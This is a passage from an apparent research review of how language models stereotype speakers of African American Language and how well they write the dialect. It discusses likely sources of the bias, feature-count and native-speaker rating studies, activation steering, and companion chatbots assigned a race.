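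One possible source of the stereotypes is mainstream English text about Black people. A model could learn from some pages that African Americans use AAL and from others the stereotype that African Americans are lazy, then associate AAL with laziness without ever reading a parody. T5's results are evidence against the simplest version of this explanation, because it associated African Americans with being passionate and artistic when the prompt named them, but AAL speakers with being dirty and ignorant. T5 wasn't trained on human feedback, so such training can't explain the difference. Still, respectful articles may use the term "African American" more often than racist posts do, so the prompt may not have drawn on what T5 learned from the worst text about Black people.

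A model may also pick up stereotypes from mainstream English text about the dialect, which is perhaps a more likely source than parody. During the Oakland controversy, people called Ebonics "lazy English", which puts the adjective right next to the dialect. A parody usually shows a foolish speaker without using the word "stupid", so the model would have to connect the portrayal with the adjective. Large models can probably do this, but the connection is already explicit in a page of complaints about bad grammar.

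A general bias against nonstandard language may also contribute. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) reports that all the models tested associated dialect speakers with negative adjectives and treated them worse in decisions. Mock AAL is unlikely to explain bias against speakers of a German dialect such as Bavarian. However, Hofmann and colleagues tested Appalachian English and text with artificial errors, and concluded that a general bias against dialects or deviations from standard English couldn't adequately explain their results. The two findings are compatible if models judge speakers of many dialects negatively but associate particular stereotypes with AAL.

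Sincere AAL text could produce some of the associations too. If much of the AAL in a corpus consists of rap lyrics, a model may learn to associate AAL speakers with aggression even though no one meant to mock them. Matched pairs don't rule this out, because they have the same meaning only in the test, and the model learned from a corpus in which subjects differed between dialects. Lyrics are a less likely source of the associations with "lazy" or "stupid".

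Human annotators are the other main possible source of the stereotypes. SpanEmo may find so much anger in AAL because raters misread it as hostile. But annotators can't be the only source, because GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 all produced the same five adjectives for AAL speakers without any training on human feedback. Those models also learned from different corpora, so the stereotypes probably don't depend on anything peculiar to C4.

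### Evidence on causation

The best test would be to train matched models with and without mock or stereotyped AAL and compare their judgments of AAL speakers. No such experiment appears to have been published. *The Dialect Tax* examined models that were already trained and acknowledges that it therefore can't identify when the disparities arose.

Some papers nonetheless treat the question as settled. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), for example, traces dialect bias to pretraining, citing the counts and filter tests by Deas and colleagues. The scarcity of AAL could explain why a model predicts it badly, but not why "lazy" becomes more likely than "kind" after an AAL sentence.

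Studies of other biases make it more plausible that pretraining text plays a causal role. *How far can bias go?* (2024) found that models reproduced and even amplified imbalances in how their pretraining data represented groups. That evidence is correlational, but *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) tested an intervention on BabyLMs, small models trained on a limited amount of text. In the training corpus, 3.39% of the sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing them all significantly reduced the models' measured bias and slightly harmed their performance. Removing the same number of harmless sentences harmed performance equally but didn't reduce bias as much, so the loss of text alone doesn't explain the reduction.

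When the researchers had a larger model rewrite the toxic sentences instead of removing them, bias fell surprisingly little. They suggest the rewriting may have introduced the larger model's own biases. The experiment is the closest available template for a test on AAL, but it measured general social bias in small models, and removing toxic sentences could leave parodies in place. The experiments that added 4chan posts to C4 also compared matched models, but they measured toxicity, not attitudes to dialect.

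Researchers can also work backward from a finished model, using data attribution methods to estimate which training texts most influenced a given output. These methods often compare how training on each text and training on the output would change the model's parameters. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) did this for a model with 8 billion parameters at the scale of C4. In principle, researchers could use the same method to find the pages that most raise the probability of "lazy" after an AAL tweet. Native speakers could then judge whether those pages are parodies, complaints about grammar or something else.

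The answer might depend on the method. In the fact-tracing study, keyword search was better at finding pages that stated a fact, while the attribution method was better at finding pages that influenced the model. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that relying on one type of method can give an incomplete view, and that someone could choose whichever method supports their claim. Attribution would therefore be most useful for choosing which texts to remove in a training experiment.

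Such an experiment would need at least three versions of a corpus: one complete, one with mock AAL removed, and one with an equal amount of sincere AAL removed. If mock AAL causes the stereotypes, removing it should weaken the covert associations more than removing sincere AAL does. A fourth version, with hostile mainstream English about Black people or their speech removed, would test the main rival explanation, that the stereotypes come from that text. Each version would need several training runs, because small models can differ by chance.

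Choosing the texts to remove would be harder than training the models, because the annotators who read C4's dialect texts barely agreed on which ones were stereotypical. Researchers could avoid this by adding text instead, for example by putting known parodies of Ebonics into one corpus and the same number of transcribed interviews with AAL speakers into another.

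## What models write when asked for African American Language

A model's associations with African American Language (AAL) affect how it judges speakers and may also affect what it writes when a user asks for the dialect or for a Black character. Two studies of models from around 2024 seem to disagree about how well models write AAL. Dunlap and McCoy counted grammatical features and found that the models' AAL differed greatly from people's. Sandoval and colleagues asked Black Americans to rate model output, and the raters found most of it acceptable.

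### Seven features in life stories and tweets

Dunlap and McCoy compared text from Gemma 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4o-mini with two collections of human text: 272 interviews from the CORAAL corpus and 110,000 tweets with vocabulary typical of AAL. They had each model write 1,000 life stories in the form of interviews, and asked it 750 times for a batch of 250 tweets. A program then searched all the text for seven features of AAL. The first table shows how many sentences per 10,000 in the interviews and life stories contained each feature.

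| Feature | Example | People | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be" | He be doing too much | 29.7 | 4.9 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Negative concord | I don't never have no problems | 514.9 | 188.5 | 231.4 | 22.6 |
| "Ain't" | I ain't doing all that | 85.2 | 253.9 | 159.4 | 0.7 |
| Zero copula | Your mama a weight-lifter | 354.7 | above the human rate | 290.6 | 633.5 |
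| "Done" for a completed action | I done lost my wallet | 11.4 | 4.4 | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Double comparative | I am more happier | 3.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Double modal | We might can go | 25.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

All three models used habitual "be" and negative concord less than half as often as people did. Their use of "ain't" varied much more. Gemma 2 used it three times as often as people did, while GPT-4o-mini used it about seven times in almost 98,000 sentences.

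The second table gives the same rates for tweets.

| Feature | People | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual "be" | 44.1 | 35.8 | 4.3 | 87.9 |
| Negative concord | 249.8 | 71.7 | 267.3 | 205.0 |
| "Ain't" | 242.3 | 201.8 | 880.5 | 116.3 |
| Zero copula | 254.6 | 98.3 | 254.3 | 254.8 |
| "Done" for a completed action | 13.5 | 13.4 | 66.1 | 3.3 |
| Double comparative | 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
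| Double modal | 2.2 | 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.1 |

Here GPT-4o-mini used habitual "be" twice as often as people did, and Llama 3 put "ain't" in nearly 9% of its sentences. Each model overuses some AAL features and underuses others, and the mix changes with the task.

The prompts probably explain much of the difference between the two tables. For the tweets, the researchers asked for African American Vernacular English by name. For the interviews, they gave the model a race, a gender and a city and told it to speak naturally, but didn't mention a dialect. Dunlap and McCoy write that they explicitly asked for AAL in their prompts, but they did so only for the tweets. GPT-4o-mini's rate of negative concord was nine times higher in the tweets than in the life stories, while the human rate was half as high in the tweets as in the life stories. The model could evidently produce the feature, but it did so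 much less when the prompt gave the speaker's race without naming a dialect. That isn't necessarily a fault, since many African Americans don't speak AAL.

### How reliable the counts are

Dunlap and McCoy report that their program was at least 96% accurate for every feature on a small set of hand-checked sentences. This figure means little for rare features. A program that never detected habitual "be" would be right about 99.7% of the human sentences, because the study found it in only 0.3% of them. For zero copula, 96% accuracy allows 400 errors per 10,000 sentences, which is more than the human count for that feature.

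The zero copula results look especially doubtful. In the interviews, "me" and "him" are among the ten subjects the program most often found before a missing verb, although AAL speakers don't normally say "him tired" for "he's tired". The program may have been counting ordinary phrases such as "made him tired". GPT-4o-mini's high rate has a similar problem. The program counted the model as dropping the verb after "it" about three times as often as people did, although AAL usually keeps the verb there. It found no cases after "he", "she" and "they", where AAL allows the omission. Most of the apparent overuse is therefore probably standard English, such as "made it hard".

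The human figures for negation may also be inaccurate. A linguist who read 500 turns from CORAAL for De Timmerman and colleagues found habitual "be" in 14 and negative concord in 12, whereas Dunlap and McCoy's program found negative concord 17 times as often as habitual "be". The two studies used different selections of interviews, but that may not fully explain such a large gap. The program may have missed many cases of "be", or it may have counted answers such as "No, I don't" as negative concord.

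Dunlap and McCoy tried to rule out noise by measuring the features again in ten small samples, supposedly of the interviews. But if the published figures are percentages of sentences, they closely match the tweets instead, with about 243 uses of "ain't" per 10,000. The check therefore probably provides no evidence about the interviews.

The results for "ain't" are the most reliable, because a program can easily detect a single word. GPT-4o-mini's lack of negative concord in the life stories is also convincing, since false detections could only have raised its count. The size of the shortfall in habitual "be" is less certain. Dunlap and McCoy say in their introduction that Llama 3 uses it at 14% of the human rate, but their tables imply 46% for the life stories and 10% for the tweets.

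### The life stories

The life stories that Dunlap and McCoy read repeatedly featured absent fathers, street crime and escape through basketball or the military. In one by Gemma 2, the mother works at the post office and always has a hot meal ready, while the father "wasn't always around". Each model's stories also closely resembled one another and repeated many phrases.

The models' texts were rarely hostile in tone. On an automatic sentiment scale from −1 to 1, the human interviews averaged 0.135, compared with 0.146 for Gemma 2, 0.160 for Llama 3 and 0.260 for GPT-4o-mini. A few characters expressed pride in Black history and culture, and many stressed giving back to the community through activism or mentoring. Dunlap and McCoy describe the texts as melodrama, with stock characters and a lesson at the end. A filter for negative language would not catch the stereotype because the stories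 present poverty and crime as obstacles that an admirable person overcomes.

The researchers had no proper comparison for these readings, however. Real interviewees sometimes talk about poverty and drugs too, and the researchers didn't count how often each subject came up in CORAAL. They also didn't ask the models for the life stories of white Americans, which might also move from hardship to success. Specific details such as gangs or an absent father are harder to explain that way, because nothing in the prompt suggested them except the character's race, gender and city.

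Dunlap and McCoy read 250 tweets from each model and found them mostly free of these themes, with generally unproblematic subjects. The prompt had suggested everyday topics such as music, sports and friends, so the models had less to invent.

### Ratings by 228 Black Americans

Sandoval and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3 and Mixtral the beginning of a real AAL interview answer or tweet and had them continue it, in at most 125 words for the interviews. Their 228 annotators made 8,654 judgments of 1,357 texts, which included the real continuations, without knowing which texts came from a model. They rated their agreement with six statements about each text from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for four statements.

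| Source of the continuation | Has AAL features | Sounds like a Black American | Mocks AAL speakers | Would offend me from a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews: people | 0.18 | 0.39 | −0.88 | −0.78 |
| Interviews: GPT-4o-mini | 1.18 | 1.01 | −0.57 | −0.86 |
| Interviews: Llama 3 | 0.86 | 0.85 | −0.46 | −0.53 |
| Interviews: Mixtral | 0.72 | 0.85 | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Tweets: people | −0.57 | −0.30 | −0.79 | −0.96 |
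| Tweets: GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.79 | −0.57 | −0.57 |
| Tweets: Llama 3 | 0.57 | 0.22 | 0.14 | −0.07 |
| Tweets: Mixtral | 0.66 | 0.37 | −0.20 | −0.55 |

The annotators saw more AAL in the model continuations than in the human ones, and the difference was statistically significant in five of the six comparisons. On average, they disagreed that the text was mocking, except for Llama 3's tweets. Those tweets were also the only texts that scored significantly worse than human writing on mockery or offensiveness.

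Sandoval and colleagues conclude that the models write AAL about as authentically as people do, but the ratings support a weaker claim. Each average comes from only about 120 ratings, so a moderate difference could easily fail to reach significance. All six of the models' average mockery ratings are higher than the human average for the same source. One or two such gaps could be chance, but all six together suggest that model text sounded slightly more mocking in general.

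The human tweets are also a poor standard for authentic AAL, because annotators tended to disagree that they had any AAL features. Readers are unlikely to take a text without AAL features as a mocking imitation of AAL, which could explain part of the gap between Llama 3's tweets and the human ones. It doesn't explain all of the gap, because GPT-4o-mini's tweets had the highest score for AAL features and still seemed less mocking than Llama 3's. How a model uses the dialect must therefore matter as well as how much it uses.

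Sounding like a Black American is also different from using AAL. Real answers from National Public Radio interviews, used as examples of White Mainstream English (WME), scored 0.15 on that statement, higher than the real AAL tweets. This is reasonable because Black Americans speak WME too.

An average is also a poor measure of the worst outputs. If 60% of ratings were −2, 15% were 0 and 25% were 2, the average would be −0.7, close to several in the table, even though annotators strongly agreed in a quarter of the ratings that the text was mocking. Sandoval and colleagues acknowledge that some outputs were problematic and print three of them, but they don't give the share of texts that annotators considered mocking.

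### Three continuations that annotators rejected

One of the three is a continuation by Mixtral that an annotator rated 2 for mockery. The real speaker had mentioned drugs, and Mixtral wrote about keeping up good grades despite them. About 34 of the continuation's 77 words have nonstandard spellings.

| In Mixtral's text | Standard English | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| "dat", "fo'" | that, for | Real AAL pronunciations |
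| "ah", "mah" | I, my | Pronunciations that AAL speakers share with many white Southerners |
| "wuz", "whut", "tuh" | was, what, to | Eye dialect, because most Americans say these words this way in casual speech |
| "made su'" | made sure | An unusual spelling that is hard to connect with any pronunciation |
| "where yuh from" | where you're from | Zero copula, which AAL grammar allows |
| "ya dig?" | you understand? | Stale slang |

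Apart from "ain't" and the one missing verb, the grammar is mainstream. The passage has no habitual "be" or negative concord, and the respelled words appear alongside formal ones such as "prioritize" and "environment". It reads as if someone had written a motivational speech in WME and then changed the spelling, much as parodists of Ebonics did with existing texts.

The message is respectable, since the speaker values education and wants to go far in life. The spelling is therefore the most likely reason for the rating. A real student would probably write this story in standard spelling, and a CORAAL transcriber would mostly use it too.

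Llama 3's rejected continuation has almost no respelling. The real speaker had been talking about a school and a rental house, which Llama 3 turned into a speech about growing up in "tough neighborhoods", appreciating the struggle and building "our own empire". It also used "you feel me?", "you know what I'm saying?" and "you hear me?" in about a hundred words. An annotator rated this text 2 for mockery as well. Its themes are close to those in the life stories, so a short prompt with a real opening does not always prevent them.

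GPT-4o-mini continued the same conversation with praise for the school, including "they be lookin' out for the kids", which is grammatical in African American Language. An annotator strongly agreed that the text would be offensive coming from a chatbot. It contains no obvious insult, though it mentions music, sports and a school that celebrates "our culture". The annotator may have objected to the cheerful tone, or to a machine speaking as a Black parent.

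There were only slightly more ratings than texts, so most texts had a single annotator. Another person might have accepted any of the three.

### How both studies can be right

GPT-4o-mini appears in both studies. Its life stories contained almost no "ain't" and very little negative concord, yet its interview continuations received the highest score for AAL features. The prompts can explain this difference. Sandoval and colleagues named the dialect, included two to five samples of it, and supplied an opening by a real speaker, while Dunlap and McCoy did none of this for the life stories.

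The interview samples greatly improved the models' answers. When Sandoval and colleagues first tried the task without them, all three models ignored the instructions, refused to answer or wrote something that didn't fit the conversation. Giving the models their own earlier answers as samples helped only slightly, because one bad answer led to more. The published ratings therefore describe the best of three methods, and few users would paste in real interview excerpts before asking for a story.

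Samples don't reliably remove stereotypes, however. In *Vernacular?*, Aich, Liu and colleagues (2024) told five models to answer opinion questions about topics such as marijuana and the police in African American English. Some runs included transcripts of YouTube videos in which African Americans gave their views on the same topic. The samples often changed the opinion a model expressed, but the researchers found stereotyped language with or without them. Models kept using stock spellings such as "dey", "dem" and "fo sho", though the speakers in the samples spoke naturally.

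Aich and colleagues measured dialect with the demographic-alignment classifier. The average score rose from 0.02 for ordinary answers to 0.26 when the prompt asked for AAL, but was only 0.20 with one sample and 0.22 with two. The classifier responds to spelling and vocabulary, so "dey" and "dem" could have produced much of the rise without any improvement in grammar. The researchers judged the stereotypes themselves and asked about subjects that invite stereotyping, so their study is weaker evidence about everyday requests than the ratings by Black Americans. But it does show that a higher AAL score doesn't necessarily mean a better portrayal.

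*Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (Fleisig, Smith and colleagues, 2024) found a similar problem across several varieties of English. Native speakers rated replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 19% worse for stereotyping when the user wrote in a nonstandard variety. The models usually replied in standard English, and asking them to imitate the user's style made their text especially prone to stereotyping. The 19% figure combines several varieties, so the figure for AAL alone could be higher or lower.

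Counting and rating also detect different faults. By Dunlap and McCoy's count, people use habitual "be" in about 30 of every 10,000 sentences, so a ten-sentence passage has only about a 3% chance of containing it. No annotator could tell from one such passage that a model uses the form too rarely. But an annotator immediately notices "wuz" or a third "you feel me?", which the count misses because neither is among the seven features. By the grammatical count, Mixtral's respelled passage would contain almost no AAL, although it was obviously an attempt at the dialect.

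The length and type of writing task also matter. A continuation takes its subject from a real person and ends within 125 words, whereas for a life story the model has to invent a family, a neighborhood and a plot. Dunlap and McCoy asked for 4,000–5,000 words, though Llama 3 and Gemma 2 averaged only about 700. Readers also have to see several of the stories to notice how similar they are. One character who escapes poverty through basketball may seem plausible, but hundreds of such characters would caricature a whole group.

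### Newer models in conversations with AAL speakers

Models released in 2025 still use less AAL than people when the prompt doesn't ask for it. De Timmerman and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 mini five turns of a CORAAL conversation and a one-line summary of what the next speaker says, without mentioning dialect. Each model wrote 50 versions of the next turn for each of 100 conversations. The researchers ran Gemini with and without reasoning before the answer.

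| Share of turns with the feature | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Zero copula | 6% | 2.0–3.2% |
| "Is" or "was" with a plural subject ("they was") | 5% | 1.9–2.5% |
| Negative concord | 3% | 0.9–2.7% |

Habitual "be" was almost absent from the models' turns and equally rare in the 100 human turns used for comparison. Because that sample is small, the true overall human rate, measured at 14%, could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 22%. The highest model rate, 7.5%, is just below that range. The program that detected the features was also trained on CORAAL, so it may detect them more easily in the human turns.

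The models used AAL features much more in some conversations than in others. For 61 conversations, GPT-4.1 mini used none of the features in any of its 50 attempts. In a few conversations, a model used at least one feature in 46 to 49 of its 50 attempts. The 50 attempts at each conversation also shared most of their wording, though this is partly because they all followed the same summary.

Not knowing the dialect doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to writing it. With reasoning, Gemini was by far the best model at identifying AAL features in the conversations, but it used them least, in 5.0% of its own turns compared with 7.1% without reasoning. De Timmerman and colleagues suggest this is because training for reasoning relies on mathematics and code, which people usually write about in standard English, but they didn't test this explanation.

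*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* tested six open models by splitting AAL tweets in two and comparing the probability each model gave to the original ending and to a WME translation of it. All six gave the WME ending a higher probability, even after an AAL beginning. The preference was strongest in tweets with negative concord, which is also the feature that GPT-4o-mini avoided most noticeably in its life stories.

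Part of this preference probably comes from differences other than dialect. The AAL endings kept the tweets' typing errors, such as "Hang Upp", while the WME versions were written by another language model. Models can usually predict clean, machine-written text more easily than hastily typed tweets.

The results varied more when the researchers asked the models directly which ending fitted better. Phi-4 chose the AAL ending about 40% of the time after an AAL beginning. Gemma 3 chose it 63% of the time in the main test but only 43% in a later test on a subset of the same corpus. Phi-4's result hardly changed between the two tests, so Gemma 3 may not be as clear an exception as its first result suggests.

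None of these models is among the most capable available in late 2026, and nobody appears to have published a comparable test of those that are. Newer models may write AAL more skillfully when asked. Whether they use it unprompted depends on how developers train them to respond as well as on their ability, and Gemini's results suggest that ability and unprompted use don't always go together.

### Steering models toward AAL

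The same researchers tried to correct the preference for WME by steering the models' internal activity. They gave each model 7,000 pairs of texts with the same meaning in AAL and WME, and calculated the average difference in activity between the two versions. To choose which layers to steer, they scrambled the AAL features in some tweets, then restored the original activity one layer at a time. They picked the four layers where this made the AAL ending most likely, and added the average difference to those layers while the model wrote.

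With steering, models chose the AAL ending after an AAL beginning 50–66% of the time, up from 30–44%. After a WME beginning, they still chose the WME ending almost as often as before. Steering also worked better than asking for AAL in the prompt or training the models further on matching examples.

Three native speakers then compared continuations of 200 AAL tweets with and without steering. They didn't know which was which.

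| Judgment | With steering | Without steering | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better match for the dialect | 73.0% | 9.8% | 17.2% |
| More natural | 63.3% | 10.6% | 26.1% |
| Flagged as exaggerated AAL | 5.1% | 35.2% | not applicable |

As the last row shows, the native speakers found exaggerated AAL in more than a third of the ordinary continuations. This is surprising, because one might expect models that lean toward WME to sound too formal. The models evidently avoid AAL in some cases and overdo it in others. The conversations with Gemini and GPT-4.1 mini were similarly uneven, as were the tweets in which Llama 3 underused habitual "be" and overused "ain't".

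The judges agreed fairly well about exaggeration, with a score of 0.71 on an agreement measure called AC1. The native speakers who rated texts in the C4 corpus hardly agreed at all about stereotyping. Their agreement was measured with kappa, which tends to be lower than AC1 when most answers are the same, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Still, whether a text sounds exaggerated is a narrower question than whether it could harm a group, and may be easier to answer consistently.

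The judges belonged to the research team, so independent speakers should repeat the comparison. The test also covered only tweets, where AAL is often performative, so steering that makes a model write more like Twitter users might not help it write an ordinary conversation or a fair life story.

### Companions with an assigned race

Users can give a companion chatbot a race without mentioning dialect, and in some models this can change the character's temperament. Wang and colleagues had three models answer questionnaires about aggression and submissiveness as characters of different races. On an aggression scale from 29 to 145, Black characters scored about 21 points higher than white ones with Ministral and 8 points higher with Qwen 3.5. GPT-5-nano showed no reliable difference. The characters could answer only by choosing fixed ratings, so the results don't show how they would talk.

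The researchers also built two companions on GPT-5-nano for their 12 interviewees. They instructed one to express its assigned race and bring it up naturally, and the other not to claim or imply any race. Interviewees selected a race for both and saw it on the screen. Most preferred the companion instructed not to claim a race, and some thought it portrayed the selected race better than the other companion did.

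Those interviewees were responding to the race shown on the screen as well as to the words. Annotators who rate whether a text sounds authentically Black may also be influenced by knowing that the speaker is supposed to be Black. In the study by Sandoval and colleagues, texts often opened with words from an interview with a Black speaker, which could have made a mediocre continuation seem more authentic. Users of a companion also see its assigned race, so they may accept dialect that would seem false to them without a name or a face.
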